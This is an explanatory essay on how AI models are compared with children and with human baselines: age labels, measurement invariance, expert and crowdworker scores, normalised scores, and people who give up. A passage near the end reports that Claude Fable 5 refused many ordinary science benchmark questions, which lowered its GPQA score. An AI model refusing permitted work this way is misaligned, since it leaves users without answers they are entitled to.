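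Elicitation means using prompts, tools, time and incentives to get the best performance out of a model or a person. It also affects children's results. More young children passed the conservation task when a naughty teddy bear moved the counters than when an adult moved them, and this wasn't taken to mean that their ability had improved. A model that fails for lack of the right prompt or tools may be most like a child who fails a reading test for lack of glasses.

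A side experiment by Zhan and colleagues supports this reading. They showed the Qwen model strips of 6 to 20 objects. When the objects were packed densely enough, the model always gave the wrong number. Yet a simple statistical classifier, trained on the numbers the model had computed from the picture, recovered the right count every time, so the information had reached the model but the model failed to use it.

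The unaided score of 44% is the better guide for someone who uploads a photograph to an ordinary chatbot, where the image may not be resized carefully. For a claim about what the models can do at all, the 72% is better, though it is only a lower limit because someone may find a better method. An age label doesn't specify whether it describes ordinary use or what the models can do at all.

The help was also worth much more on some kinds of task than on others:

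| Type of task | Questions | Adults (%) | Four models, original picture (%) | Same models, resized with close-ups (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telling shapes apart | 163 | 92 | 42 | 78 |
| Continuing patterns | 51 | 98 | 64 | 90 |
| Three-dimensional objects | 91 | 95 | 40 | 68 |
| Following lines and paths | 83 | 95 | 40 | 51 |

The models came within eight points of the adults on patterns but were still 44 points behind on following lines. Much of what Chen and colleagues found in January therefore seems to be a real weakness that bigger pictures don't fix.

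Even on line-following tasks, the benefit of letting a model inspect the image depends on the model. In *VISTA*, Han, Hu and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol the 39 BabyVision questions that involve mazes or connecting lines. It scored 41.0% without help and 63.2% when it could enlarge parts of the picture and read the colours of single pixels. In Chen and colleagues' results, GPT-5.2 scored about 23% on the same two kinds of task, and the adults about 92%. When Zhan and colleagues gave their four models the same inspection method without resizing, scores rose by only 2 points on line-following tasks as a whole.

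The evidence on the strongest recent models is less direct. In *Hard Vision, Easy Vision*, Rasheed, Kurpath and colleagues (2026) used BabyVision as one of 55 benchmarks in a study of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and five other models, but they report averages for each visual ability, with no separate score for BabyVision. GPT-6 Astra scored 86.1% on telling fine details apart, compared with 96.5% for people, and 96.0% on two-dimensional spatial reasoning, compared with 95.8% for people. The largest remaining gaps they found are in work like identifying cell types in pathology images, which no six-year-old can do either.

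Kimi K3's score of 81% cannot be converted to an age. The only people who took all 388 questions were the 16 adults, and the later studies did not repeat the 20-question test that the children took. The January comparison became outdated within the year. Anyone can update the models' scores by running the questions again, but estimating an age for newer models would require another comparison on questions that children have answered.

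### Tests modelled on the Wechsler scales

Other researchers have started from the intelligence tests that psychologists use with children, chiefly Wechsler's. Publishers have set age norms for these tests by testing large samples of children at every age. Those norms apply only to the published versions, so researchers who adapt the tasks for a computer have a new test without norms.

*Children's Intelligence Tests Pose Challenges for MLLMs?* (Ye, Guan and colleagues, 2026) presents KidGym, a set of 12 small computer games, each with three levels of difficulty. A model might sort objects into baskets, collect keys to get through a maze, or put a picture back together. The main results include a single set of human scores, between 92% and 100%, without ages, although the title suggests a comparison with children. The scores can therefore show that a model does worse than people who find the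 games easy, but not which age group it performs like.

The results still help show which tasks were hard for the models of 2025. The best model could complete a picture of a nameable thing, such as a goldfish with its head missing, 83% of the time at the easiest level. With abstract arrangements of blocks, the best model scored 30%, and guessing would have given 25%. In another game, the player has to collect a given number of objects. People never failed, but the best model failed more than a quarter of the time even at the easiest level, usually because it mistook a cluster of two or three objects for one. Sharper images helped several models here, as they did on BabyVision.

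Ye and colleagues also had to redefine some of the abilities. A child has to hold in mind which objects were on the screen, but a model can reread the whole history of the game at every step, so the researchers define a model's "memory" as making good use of that history. Three of the models scored 99% or better at every level of the game that tests only memory. Those scores reflect the models' access to the history as much as their ability, so it would be odd to convert them into an age.

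In *Evaluating Cognitive Age Alignment in Interactive AI Agents*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) present ChildAgentEval, a test of ten web-based tasks inspired by the Wechsler test for children aged 6 to 16. They wrote new tasks because the clinical items are protected, then used established age-norm tables to convert raw scores into scores for each age. Those tables are based on children who took the clinical test with an examiner. Getting 15 correct answers on the web tasks may not be as hard as getting 15 on the clinical test, so the resulting IQs are at best rough.

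Shen and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether a model can behave like a child of a given age, which would be useful in a tutor. Simply telling it to do so didn't work. GPT-5.4 earned 53% of the available points when told to act as a seven-year-old, 46% as a thirteen-year-old and 52% as a sixteen-year-old. When it was given detailed limits on vocabulary, memory and reasoning, its scores rose with the assigned age, from 41% to 50%. A low score from such a system may therefore reflect its instructions, a problem Binet and Simon did not have when they tested Paris schoolchildren.

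GPT-5.4's scores varied widely between abilities. When it played a sixteen-year-old without the extra limits, its overall IQ was 103, almost exactly average. The four parts of that score were 137 for verbal comprehension, 167 for working memory, 52 for visual and abstract reasoning, and 68 for processing speed. On real norms, fewer than one sixteen-year-old in a thousand would score as low as 52. The standard Wechsler tables don't go as high as 167, which the model scored by repeating strings of digits and letters without a mistake, an easy task for a computer.

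## Does an AI that scores like a six-year-old have a six-year-old's abilities?

An age label can hide a profile as uneven as GPT-5.4's, because it relies on the assumption that abilities are acquired in a typical order. Children tend to acquire abilities in roughly the same order, so a teacher can infer from a child's total score roughly which questions the child got right and what else the child can probably do. An AI system that acquires abilities in a different order can reach a six-year-old's total without having a six-year-old's abilities. Most of the evidence suggests that current systems do this, with some exceptions among small models.

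### Equal totals, opposite answers

The Danish mathematician Georg Rasch put the assumption into a formula in 1960. In the Rasch model, each person has an ability θ and each question has a difficulty δ, both on the same scale, and

P(correct) = e^(θ−δ) / (1 + e^(θ−δ))

A child whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it correctly. The chance is 88% if the child's ability is two units above the difficulty and 12% if it is two units below.

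Suppose a test has five questions about counting ducks in a picture (δ = −2) and five about fractions (δ = 2). A child with θ = 0 should average five correct answers, mostly on the ducks. One such child gets all the ducks right and all the fractions wrong, and an AI model does the opposite:

| | Counting ducks | Fractions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 5 |
| AI model | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 |

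Under the Rasch model, the total score contains all the information in the answers about ability. The child and the AI have the same total, so both get θ = 0 and would get the same age label. But the AI's answers would be almost impossible for anyone who fits the Rasch model. When two sets of answers have the same total, θ cancels out of the ratio of their probabilities. Here that ratio is e^20, so the child's answers are about 485 million times as likely as the AI's, whatever the person's ability.

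The formula could still describe the AI model if counting were hard for it and fractions easy. The test would then lack measurement invariance between children and AI models. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give the standard definition:

F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y)

X stands for the answers, ξ for the trait being tested, y for a particular level of it and g for a group. The equation requires people with the same level of the trait to have the same distribution of answers, whatever their group. In the Rasch model, this means every question has the same δ in both groups. Tests can fail this condition among people too. A mathematics test full of long word problems will underrate children still learning the language.

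### Children in three countries

*LEVANTE-bench* (Tan, Cardinal and colleagues, 2026) contains the largest dataset so far for checking whether children and AI models find the same things hard. It includes answers from 1,547 children aged 5 to 12: 1,020 in Colombia, who took the tests at school; 339 in Germany, who took them at home; and 188 in Canada, who took them in a laboratory.

The children did six multiple-choice tasks. In the vocabulary and sentence tasks, they chose the picture that matched what they heard. The mathematics questions ranged from recognising numbers to fractions. In matrix reasoning, they completed a pattern of images, and in mental rotation, they told a turned shape from its mirror image. The last task used stories about what characters believe and feel. Because the software picked questions to suit each child, the researchers used the Rasch model and closely related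 models to put about 309,000 answers on common scales. They then gave the questions to 22 AI models that accept pictures, at least ten times each in English, and shuffled the answer options between runs.

The models did well on vocabulary, sentences and mathematics, and poorly on matrix reasoning. On mental rotation they all scored about 50%, the same as guessing. No single age fits these results. Some of the weakness may come from the set-up. The researchers resized every image to 512 by 512 pixels, and larger images had raised scores considerably on BabyVision. Specialised vision networks can do mental rotation well, so not all AI fails at it.

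Tan and colleagues compared the models with the children at three levels of detail. At the level of whole tasks, the more capable models broadly had difficulty with the same tasks as the children. But even the commercial models' pattern of difficulty matched the children's less closely than the patterns of two random halves of the children matched each other. Because there were only six tasks, this result depends heavily on one or two of them, chiefly vocabulary and mental rotation.

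Agreement was weaker on individual questions within a task. The correlations between how easy a question was for children and how often a model got it right were mostly positive but small. Children were relatively good at addition and much worse at multiplication and fractions, while the models had most trouble counting objects in a picture. Children found flat shapes easier to rotate than solid ones, while the models did better with solid ones. GPT 5.3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro got every mathematics question in the analysis right, so their correlations with children in mathematics could not be calculated.

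These results make measurement invariance hard to assume, though they don't formally test it. The LEVANTE project doesn't even support comparing the abilities of children in different countries, because the samples and settings differed too much. Comparing those children with a computer program requires at least as much caution.

### Do models make children's mistakes?

The third comparison looked at wrong answers. Suppose half the children in some group choose the right picture, 40% choose picture B, and 5% choose each of the other two. A model that also chooses B 40% of the time may share the children's misunderstanding. A model that is right just as often but chooses picture D 40% of the time probably doesn't. Tan and colleagues measured the difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

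D = Σ d × ln(d / m)

where d is the share of children who choose an option, m is the share of the model's runs that end in that option, and the sum covers all the options. The first model in the example has a divergence of 0 from the children, and the second has 0.73.

These results give the age label some support, because small models seem to fail some tasks in somewhat the same way young children do. In mathematics, sentence understanding and the stories about beliefs, the smallest models' answers were closest to those of the least able children, who were often the youngest, while larger models' answers were closer to those of more able children. On vocabulary and matrix reasoning, the match depended more on the particular model, and on mental rotation the models barely differed.

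Part of the match may arise because a small model that guesses will resemble young children who guess, even if it shares none of their misunderstandings. The measure also heavily penalizes models that always give the same answer. If 5% of children choose an option that a model never chooses, that option alone adds about 1.2 to the divergence under the paper's settings, more than the whole difference in the example above. A large model that always answers correctly will therefore look most like the children who rarely make mistakes.

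In *DEVBENCH*, an earlier benchmark from the same laboratory, Tan, Yu and colleagues (2024) used a similar method for language alone. They compared models with children and adults on seven tasks and found that more accurate models also answered more like people. In one task, toddlers heard a word and looked at one of two pictures, and the best models matched the toddlers about as closely as two halves of the toddler sample matched each other. The match was much weaker for grammar. On sentences like "The brown horse chases the white dog", the best model's divergence from 11- and 12-year-olds was 0.58, compared with 0.03 between two halves of the child sample and 0.91 for an untrained network.

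*DEVBENCH* also gives a reason to be cautious about striking results from small samples. An untrained network grouped objects more like infants did than any trained model did. The closest trained model had learned from video recorded by a baby's head-mounted camera, but because the untrained network was closer still, this result doesn't show that a baby's experience produces a baby's categories.

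A model that does worse than people usually becomes more like them as it improves. Once it outperforms them, further gains can make it less like them, because people make mistakes. *More Accurate, Less Human* (Athreya and Malladi, 2026) tested 45 vision models on recognising objects from silhouettes. Thirty-four were more accurate than the ten human observers, but only four of these shared the observers' mistakes as consistently as the observers shared one another's.

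Their measure, κ (kappa), corrects for the agreement expected from accuracy alone. If a person and a model are each right 80% of the time, independently, they will both be right or both be wrong on 68% of pictures (0.8² + 0.2²). If they actually match on 84%, then κ = (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5. The paper's title overstates its result, since accuracy and κ had a modest positive correlation across the models (0.38). For age labels, it matters more that human likeness didn't carry over well between tasks. A model that resembled people on silhouettes might not resemble them when it grouped colours.

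### Can a human test measure an AI system at all?

Sühr and colleagues argue that researchers should stop giving human tests to AI systems and develop new ones. They compare the practice to strapping a heart-rate monitor to a robot arm: the monitor may show a number, but the robot has no pulse. Psychologists choose test questions and decide what the scores mean by studying how a particular population answers. An AI system doesn't belong to that population, so its answers may relate differently to the trait being tested, and the trait may not even exist in the system in a comparable form.

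A model can score like an ordinary person on a personality test even if it gives every statement the same rating. These tests ask people to rate statements from 1 to 5, and agreeing with a reversed statement counts against the trait. Suppose half the statements are reversed and a model answers 4 to everything. Its answers to the reversed statements are scored as 2, so its average is 3, which is within the range of human averages in one reference sample (about 2.9 to 3.7).

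Sühr and colleagues doubt that invariance holds even between AI models. MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test, has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry. If further training on law raises a model's law score by 20 percentage points, the model gets about 353 more questions right. That is more than it could gain by going from zero to a perfect score in chemistry, but hardly anyone would call the improvement in law an increase in general intelligence. Sühr and colleagues accept that benchmarks can still rank models usefully, which requires much less than measuring a trait.

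Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist who studies analogy and abstraction, raises a related objection in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* (2026). Human tests rely on assumptions about the people who take them, for instance that they haven't memorised a vast number of similar questions. A test that works well for people can therefore give misleading results for a system that breaks those assumptions.

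This applies to adults and experts as much as to children. The bar exam is a reasonable test for people because those who pass can usually do other things lawyers need to do, including checking that a case exists. Sühr and colleagues mention three lawyers whom a Wyoming judge sanctioned for citing cases that an AI system had invented. Saying that an AI "passes the bar exam" or "has a six-year-old's vocabulary" can mislead readers who assume it also has the other abilities that usually go with those results in people.

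Evaluators who use adult norms can limit their claims to the task they tested. If a system translates 200 real consent forms as accurately as professional translators, a hospital can use that result for consent forms without assuming that the system understands Korean as a translator does. An age label is harder to limit in this way because, like a mental age, it makes readers think of all of a child's abilities.

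The objection can also be taken too far, because how hard people find a question often predicts whether models will fail it. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) tested 32 models on addition, anagrams, geography, science and editing text. They rated each question by the percentage of people they expected to fail it. Except for one family of models on addition, the harder a question was for people, the more often models got it wrong. Time horizons, which rate an AI system by the length of the tasks it can complete, depend on a similar link.

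Zhou and colleagues found a strong link where *LEVANTE-bench* found a weak one, probably because their questions covered a much wider range of difficulty. They included sums with up to 100 digits and anagrams of 3 to 20 letters, and almost any solver will find the longest ones harder. Questions written for children of 5 to 12 are closer together in difficulty and differ more in kind, so the ones that are hard for children can more easily differ from the ones that are hard for models.

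Zhou and colleagues also found that models kept failing some very easy questions. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on questions of medium and high difficulty. A model might add 50-digit numbers correctly and then get 3913 + 92 wrong. The study covered models from 2020 to 2023, so its error rates are out of date, but *LEVANTE-bench* found a similar pattern in models that could do fractions but had trouble counting. Anyone told that a system is like a six-year-old will expect it to do whatever a five-year-old can, and the evidence gives little support for that.

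### Developmental methods without the ages

Evaluators can drop age labels and still use the experimental methods of developmental psychology. Michael Frank, a Stanford psychologist who also worked on *DEVBENCH* and *LEVANTE-bench*, recommended this in *Baby steps in evaluating the capacities of large language models* (2023). He compared studying a language model to meeting an alien intelligence, and noted that psychologists have long studied one kind of alien, human children. Infants can't explain their answers and may succeed for reasons the experimenter didn't intend, so psychologists have had to become good at ruling out other explanations.

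One way to check whether a test score reflects the ability being tested is to use control conditions. In 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed that the horse Clever Hans failed when the questioner didn't know the answer or kept out of sight. Another is to use new material, so that memory can't help. Melanie Mitchell and Martha Lewis gave people and GPT models puzzles such as "if abc changes to abd, what does pqrs change to?", then repeated them with a shuffled alphabet or with symbols in place of letters. People did about as well as before, but the models did substantially worse.

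Mitchell's longest example is about infants. In a 2007 experiment, babies watched a wooden circle with googly eyes try to climb a hill. A triangle pushed it up and a square pushed it down, and the babies then nearly always reached for the helpful triangle. Five years later, other researchers noticed that the circle bounced when it reached the top. When they moved the bounce to the episodes with the unhelpful square, babies preferred the square. One of the original researchers disputed this in 2015, and in 2024 a replication across 37 laboratories found no significant preference for the helper. If someone had used the 2007 result as a norm and claimed that an AI system judged others like a six-month-old, the failed replication would have undermined that claim too.

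Developmental psychologists also worry about task demands, the things a test requires besides the ability it is meant to measure. A child may understand a story and still fail because the question is too long to remember. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, found that such demands hide more of what smaller models can do than of what larger ones can. In *LEVANTE-bench*, one very small model scored from 48% to 84% on vocabulary, depending on the instructions. It did worst when told to reason step by step, because small models tended to use up their allotted text before answering.

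None of these methods requires an age norm. A control condition can show that a model relies on a shortcut even if no child has ever taken the test. But the age at which children pass a test means little until researchers have used methods like these to establish how children pass it.

### Can a score show how a child learns?

Even if a model passed exactly the questions that six-year-olds pass, calling it a six-year-old would suggest that it also learns like one. Children that age learn a great deal over the next year by trying things out. Alison Gopnik, a developmental psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, thinks this kind of learning makes children different from current AI models in kind, not just in amount.

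*Imitation versus Innovation* (Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik, 2023) describes large models as cultural technologies, ways of passing on what other people have already worked out. Gopnik groups them with writing, print and libraries. Children imitate, but they also find things out for themselves. In an October 2025 interview on Conversations with Tyler (*Alison Gopnik on Childhood Learning, AI as a Cultural Technology*), she described her two-year-old son with a spoon and a whole avocado. He banged the avocado, turned it over and got almost none of it into his mouth. She regards such play as experiment.

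Gopnik also rejects the idea of a single scale of general intelligence, because some abilities trade off against each other. Exploring widely helps with discovering something unexpected, but sticking to what usually works is better for most school tests. Younger children do better on one task from her field, which uses a "blicket detector", a box that switches on when the right objects are on it. When people only watch someone else try objects, preschool children are more willing than adults to conclude that the box needs two objects together. If scores on that task were converted to age equivalents, higher scores would correspond to younger ages.

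Her interviewer, the economist Tyler Cowen, objected that AI models were already proving theorems, and that they beat most economists on problems he had just made up. Gopnik replied that the models reproduce patterns of reasoning that people have written down. Progress in mathematics since then has supported Cowen, but Gopnik applies a different standard. She wants to see a system explore the external world by itself and change what it thinks as a result, according to a 2026 report by the John Templeton Foundation. At the same event she said that four-year-olds were "incredibly good" at coming up with something new, adults "not so good" and large models "terrible".

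A study she co-wrote makes "terrible" hard to defend. In *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026) let adults and AI models run their own tests on a version of the blicket detector in a text-based game. To turn on, the machine needed either any one of the right objects or all of them together, which gave 32 possible explanations with four objects. When it needed all the right objects, 34 of 51 adults (67%) identified both the rule and the objects. GPT-5 did so in 22 of 24 attempts (92%), but the other five models all did worse than the adults.

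Successful adults in Samiei and colleagues' study needed 11.2 tests on average, slightly more than GPT-5's 10.4. Samiei and colleagues stress that the best people searched more efficiently, averaging 8.5 tests, but these were six participants selected for their performance. No children took part, so we can't tell from the study whether a four-year-old would have beaten GPT-5. The test world was also small, and the possible actions were known in advance, which isn't the case for a child exploring a real object.

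## Which people stand for "human" in task-specific baselines, and how far does the choice move the result?

Whether GPT-5 searched more efficiently than people on the blicket machine depends on whether the comparison is with the average successful adult or the six best. Other task-specific baselines have the same weakness, and the gaps between groups of people are often much larger. In each row of the table below, one AI model scored above one group of people and below another on the same test. MMLU covers 57 school, university and professional subjects, GPQA covers graduate-level science, and FrontierMath contains very hard mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI.

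| Test | Model | Model's score (%) | People it beat (%) | People who beat it (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | GPT-3 (2020) | 43.9 | 34.5 (crowdworkers) | 89.8 (estimated experts) |
| GPQA | GPT-4 (2023) | 39 | 34 (skilled non-experts) | 65 (experts) |
| FrontierMath contest | o4-mini (2025) | 22 | 19 (average team) | 35 (all teams pooled) |

A journalist could have called any of these models either better or worse than humans and cited a real number for either claim. Among other evaluators, the makers of the puzzle test ARC-AGI-3 recruited members of the public, and OpenAI recruited practising professionals for GDPval, its test of paid work. Romero and colleagues would rather estimate how the whole world's population would score.

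### Crowdworkers and estimated experts

One of the two human figures published with MMLU comes from workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small online jobs for pay. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) report in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* that these workers answered 34.5% of the questions correctly. Guessing gives 25%, because each question has four options. The workers had no special training in subjects such as law and medicine, so their score is about what one would expect.

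Hendrycks and colleagues estimated the 89.8% expert score rather than measuring it on a group of experts. They used the 95th percentile of real candidates on the exams that supplied their questions, which was about 87% for the US medical licensing exams. Where they had no such figure, they made "an educated guess". A candidate at the 95th percentile has outscored nearly everyone else who prepared for the same exam, so this standard is well above a typical professional. The score is also an average across all 57 subjects, and no single person is in the top 5% in medicine, law, physics and everything else. GPT-3 scored below the expert estimate in every subject.

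Crowdworkers can also be a poor substitute for other non-specialists. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), people had to decide whether "they" in a text meant one person or several. Native English speakers from the recruitment site Prolific got about 69% right, while local students who spoke English as a second language got 80.8%. Prolific workers who said they had expertise in English did no better (68.5%) than those who didn't (69.0%), perhaps because the site didn't make clear that this meant expertise in linguistics. The researchers wanted to know whether models could do the work of student assistants, and a model that scored 75% would have beaten the crowdworkers but not the students.

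### How GPQA's human scores were passed

GPQA comes with two human baselines. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that highly skilled people from outside a question's field got 34% right, even with ample time and web access, while people who had a PhD in the field or were working towards one got 65%. The outsiders were educated and had enough time, so most of the 31-point gap must come from expertise in the field.

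Discounting the mistakes that the experts later recognised raises their score to 74%. That is a reasonable estimate of what a careful expert can do with a second look, but it is a little unfair as a standard for models unless their careless mistakes are discounted too.

Companies usually report their models' scores on GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions. A question got into Diamond if both of its expert testers answered it correctly and most of the non-experts did not. Because the questions were selected using the original testers' answers, those answers can't provide a fair human score for Diamond. This selection may explain part of the gap between Aschenbrenner's figure of about 80% for experts and the figure of about 70% that Romero and colleagues give for Diamond.

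Keenable's *Claude’s highest reported GPQA score rose 59.4 points in 27 months* lists the best published Diamond scores for nine of Anthropic's Claude models. The first of them, Claude 2.1, scored 31.9% in November 2023, below every human group. The later ones reached the human scores in this order:

| Human group | Human score (%) | First Claude model to reach it | Model's score (%) | Release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
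| Skilled non-experts with web access | 34 | Claude 3 Sonnet | 40.4 | March 2024 |
| Experts | 65 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 65.0 | June 2024 |
| Experts on Diamond | about 70 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 84.8 | February 2025 |
| Experts, own mistakes discounted | 74 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 84.8 | February 2025 |

Only the 70% comes from the same questions as the models' scores. The test settings also changed, which probably explains why Claude Opus 4 scored 79.6% in May 2025, below the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Other companies' models passed some of these baselines earlier. GPT-4 was already above the non-experts when GPQA appeared in late 2023, and *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) puts the first models above the expert range roughly a year after that. AI therefore reached "human level" on GPQA before the end of 2023 if the baseline is non-experts, and about a year later if it is experts.

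The choice of human baseline no longer matters for the best models. The top score listed in LLM Reference's *GPQA* is 96.4%, which Google's Gemini 4 Argon achieved in an Epoch AI test in October 2026. Artificial Analysis measured 96.3% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Each model missed about seven of the 198 questions. The testing company Vals AI reports in *GPQA Diamond* that it has stopped running the benchmark on new models because scores are so close to the maximum.

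### Mathematics teams

Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* describes a 2025 FrontierMath contest at MIT with about forty participants, some of them exceptional undergraduates and others specialists who had a graduate degree or were working towards one. The organisers split them into eight teams and gave each team four and a half hours to solve 23 problems. Teams could use the internet and write code, but couldn't use generative AI. The average team solved 19% of the problems and OpenAI's o4-mini solved 22%. The eight teams together solved 35%, counting every problem that at least one of them got right.

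With only 23 problems, those percentages correspond to about 4.4 problems for the average team, five for o4-mini and eight for all the teams together. o4-mini therefore beat the average team by less than one problem.

Both human figures are hard to interpret. The advanced problems came from four fields, and no team had specialists in all four, so the average probably understates what a well-chosen team could do. In the pooled figure, people had eight chances at each problem, while o4-mini had one. In a later Epoch AI test, GPT-5's score on the main FrontierMath problems rose from 29% with one attempt to 43% with eight. A fair comparison would match the eight teams together against a model with eight attempts, although eight runs of one model probably differ less than eight groups of people do.

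Research-level problems also made up 70% of the contest, compared with 40% of the full benchmark. When Epoch AI reweighted the results to correct for this, the human scores rose to 30% for the average team and 52% for the teams together. But the same correction gives o4-mini 37%, and it actually scored 19% on the full benchmark. If the correction overstates people's scores by the same proportion, they would have scored only about 15% and 27%. Checking this would require giving people more of the problems.

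Even the highest of these estimates is too low to matter for current models. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 solved 87% of the main problems in 2026, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*.

### Specialists who predict experiments

Sehwag, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *SciPredict*, tried to match people to questions much more closely. They described the set-ups of 405 experiments in physics, chemistry and biology, and asked specialists and models to predict the results. All the experiments came from papers published after March 2025, so that models couldn't have learned the answers in training. The specialists got about 20% right, and the models between 14% and 26%.

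Sehwag and colleagues say they matched people to 33 narrow subfields according to their active research, but their list of matches is looser than that. It includes zoology among the specialties of people who answered questions on quantum physics and on lasers, and "digital technologies applied to education" under organic chemistry. The percentages they give for degrees and fields fit a group of 39 people, including seven physicists who would have had to cover nine subfields of physics. Better matching might well raise the human score.

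The average of 20% also leaves out a large difference in usefulness. The specialists rated how feasible it was to predict each result without running the experiment. They got about 5% right where they thought prediction impossible and about 80% where they thought it very feasible. The models got about 20% right regardless of how feasible they thought prediction was. Although the best model had a higher average, a laboratory deciding which experiments to skip would get better advice from the specialists, because they could say which of their predictions to trust.

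### Experienced AI researchers

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compared models with some of the most qualified people in any baseline. It is designed to measure how well a researcher plans machine-learning experiments and learns from the results. Its 24 baseliners (people who do benchmark tasks for comparison with AI systems) had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford, and had research experience related to their task. Before starting, each spent 4 to 16 paid hours reading about the field.

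People and models worked under the same rules. They described experiments to a coding agent, which ran them and reported back, and they had 40 hours of computing time on one high-end chip. At least two people attempted each of the eight tasks. Jaffe and Sherburn used the best human attempt on each task as the expert baseline but averaged six runs for each model.

Claude Opus 5.5 still did slightly better than the best expert. Its final results were 1.14 times as good as the expert baseline, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.01 to 1.31. GPT-6 Astra's figure was 1.13, but its interval included 1, so it may have been no better than the experts. Jaffe and Sherburn prefer to compare the computing time needed to reach the same score. By that measure, Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts in the same runs.

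Jaffe and Sherburn's tasks were small and gave quick, clear scores, which makes them easier than much real research. When they hid the scoring method on four tasks, the efficiency of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54 times the expert baseline. The experts never tried that harder version, so the drop doesn't show that they would have beaten the model at it.

### The human-normalised score

Researchers often combine a model's score, a human score and the score from random play or guessing into a single number:

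human-normalised score = (model − random) / (human − random)

The normalised score divides a model's margin over guessing by the chosen people's margin, so guessing scores 0 and matching those people scores 1. On MMLU, GPT-3 beat guessing by 18.9 points and the crowdworkers beat guessing by 9.5, so GPT-3 scores 18.9 / 9.5 ≈ 2.0 against them, or twice human performance. The estimated experts are 64.8 points above guessing, so the same GPT-3 answers score 18.9 / 64.8 ≈ 0.29 against them, or less than a third of human performance.

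Normalised scores become unstable when the people in the baseline score barely above chance. Gemini 4 Argon's 96.4% on GPQA gives a normalised score of 7.9 against the non-experts, who scored 34%, and 1.8 against the experts, who scored 65%. If a different group of non-experts had scored 31%, which could easily happen, the model's normalised score would rise from 7.9 to 11.9. The same three-point drop for the experts would only raise it from 1.8 to 1.9.

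The measure became popular through Atari video games. In 2015 researchers at DeepMind scored their system against one professional games tester on 49 games, and it reached or beat the tester's level on many of them. In 2019 other researchers proposed human world records as the standard, and systems that had seemed superhuman mostly fell far short. Suppose random play earns 100 points in a game, the tester earns 1,100 and the record is 20,100. A system that earns 2,100 would have a normalised score of 2.0 against the tester and 0.1 against the record holder.

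Jaffe and Sherburn's figure of 1.14 is also a normalised score, averaged over tasks. Random guessing makes no sense for designing experiments, so they used a deliberately weak starting solution instead. That choice also affects the result, because a weaker starting solution moves every normalised score closer to 1.

### Average, median or best person

Suppose ten crowdworkers take a four-option test. Seven try hard and each score 80%, while three click at random and each score 25%. Their mean score is 63.5% and their median is 80%, so a model that scores 70% is above the mean but below the median. The median is usually a better baseline when a minority may not be trying, though it won't help if most people are careless.

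Taking the best person raises the standard further, and it keeps rising as the evaluator recruits more people. Suppose skill follows a normal distribution (a bell curve), and measure it in standard deviations above the mean. If two people score a and b, the better score is

(a + b)/2 + |a − b|/2

The first part averages zero. The difference a − b has a standard deviation of √2, and the size of a normally distributed difference averages √(2/π) times its standard deviation. The expected best is therefore ½ × √2 × √(2/π) = 1/√π ≈ 0.56. For k people the general formula is

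E(best of k) = k ∫ x φ(x) Φ(x)^(k−1) dx

where φ is the height of the bell curve at x and Φ is the share of people below x.

| People tested | Expected best, in standard deviations above the mean | Percentile of that score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 71 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 80 |
| 8 | 1.42 | 92 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 94 |

If experts average 60 points with a standard deviation of 15, the better of two should score about 68 and the best of ten about 83. A model that scores 75 would therefore beat the best expert in a study that tested two and lose to the best expert in a study that tested ten, even though both studies drew from the same pool of experts.

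*TasteVal* had an average of three people per task. If the formula fits, its expert baseline was about 0.85 standard deviations above the average for such experts. This makes Opus 5.5's narrow lead more impressive than it looks, because a typical baseliner would have done worse. But attempts differ partly by luck, and the best attempt tends to be a lucky one. Different people also won different tasks, so the baseline is the performance of a panel whose best result is picked each time.

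### People who give up

In a hypothetical test, ten accountants attempt a difficult audit. Six finish with an average of 80 points, and four give up. The human baseline is 80 if the evaluator leaves out the four who gave up, and 48 if the evaluator scores them as zero. A model that scores 60 is below the first baseline but above the second.

It isn't always right to count people who give up as failures, or to leave them out. Someone who gives up because the work is too hard has failed, and leaving them out makes people look better than they are. But someone who gives up because the pay is poor has shown little about their ability. Leaving people out can also distort average times. If slow people tend to quit, an average over those who finished will make the task look quicker than it is. Evaluators should report how many people gave up and, where possible, the score both with those people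 counted as failures and with them left out.

AI models can give up too, by refusing to answer. Claude Fable 5 refused many science questions because of Anthropic's safety rules. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Vals AI gave it 93.2% on GPQA Diamond when an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered the questions that Fable 5 refused. When refusals counted as failures, the score fell to 55.6%, and the model dropped from second place to 94th. This change moved the score from well above the experts' to below it. The lower score is closer to what a user of Fable 5 alone would have got, since the higher one includes Opus 4.8's answers.

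The rule doesn't always matter. Opus 5.5 refused one of the eight tasks in *TasteVal*, and Jaffe and Sherburn treated that task as missing. When they dropped it for everyone, including the experts, Opus 5.5's efficiency advantage fell only from 2.30 to 2.25.

### Pay, time, tools and specialty

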